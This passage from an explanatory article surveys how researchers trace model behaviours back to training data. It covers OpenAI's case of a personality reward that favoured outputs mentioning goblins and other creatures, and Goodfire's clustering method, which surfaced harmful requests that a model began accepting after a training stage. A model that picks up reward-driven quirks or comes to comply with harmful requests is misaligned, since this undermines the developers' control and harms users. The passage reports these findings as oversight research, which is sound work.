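In most of these studies, someone had already identified the behavior. Even *Concept Influence* (2026), which replaces the single query with a broader concept, requires a user to choose the concept. People also noticed the behavior first in a real case at OpenAI, described in its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company's chatbots had started to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Users complained about the tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after one release.

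The increase did not especially alarm OpenAI at the time. A few months later, goblin mentions rose further with another model, GPT-5.4, and a second analysis gave the first clue to the cause. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that the reward for this personality scored those with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. By then, GPT-5.5 had already started training. A search of its training data for "goblin" and "gremlin" found many examples, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Counting and word searches were enough to trace the habit, without influence scores, because people had first noticed an odd word. A habit with no distinctive word would have been much harder to trace this way.

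Goodfire made a first attempt to find behaviors without naming one in advance. Its researchers took random training pairs and random prompts from real conversations, and calculated the similarity score for every combination of prompt and pair. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. Some groups corresponded to harmless changes, such as longer greetings or different formatting. Others contained harmful requests that the model had refused before this stage of training but accepted afterward.

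This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding an unsuspected problem by linking training examples to a model's behavior. A person still had to read the groups and decide which were worrying. The harmful groups also included requests both with and without a formatting instruction, so the specific weakness was not obvious from them. Goodfire's researchers don't claim the method would have found that weakness on its own.
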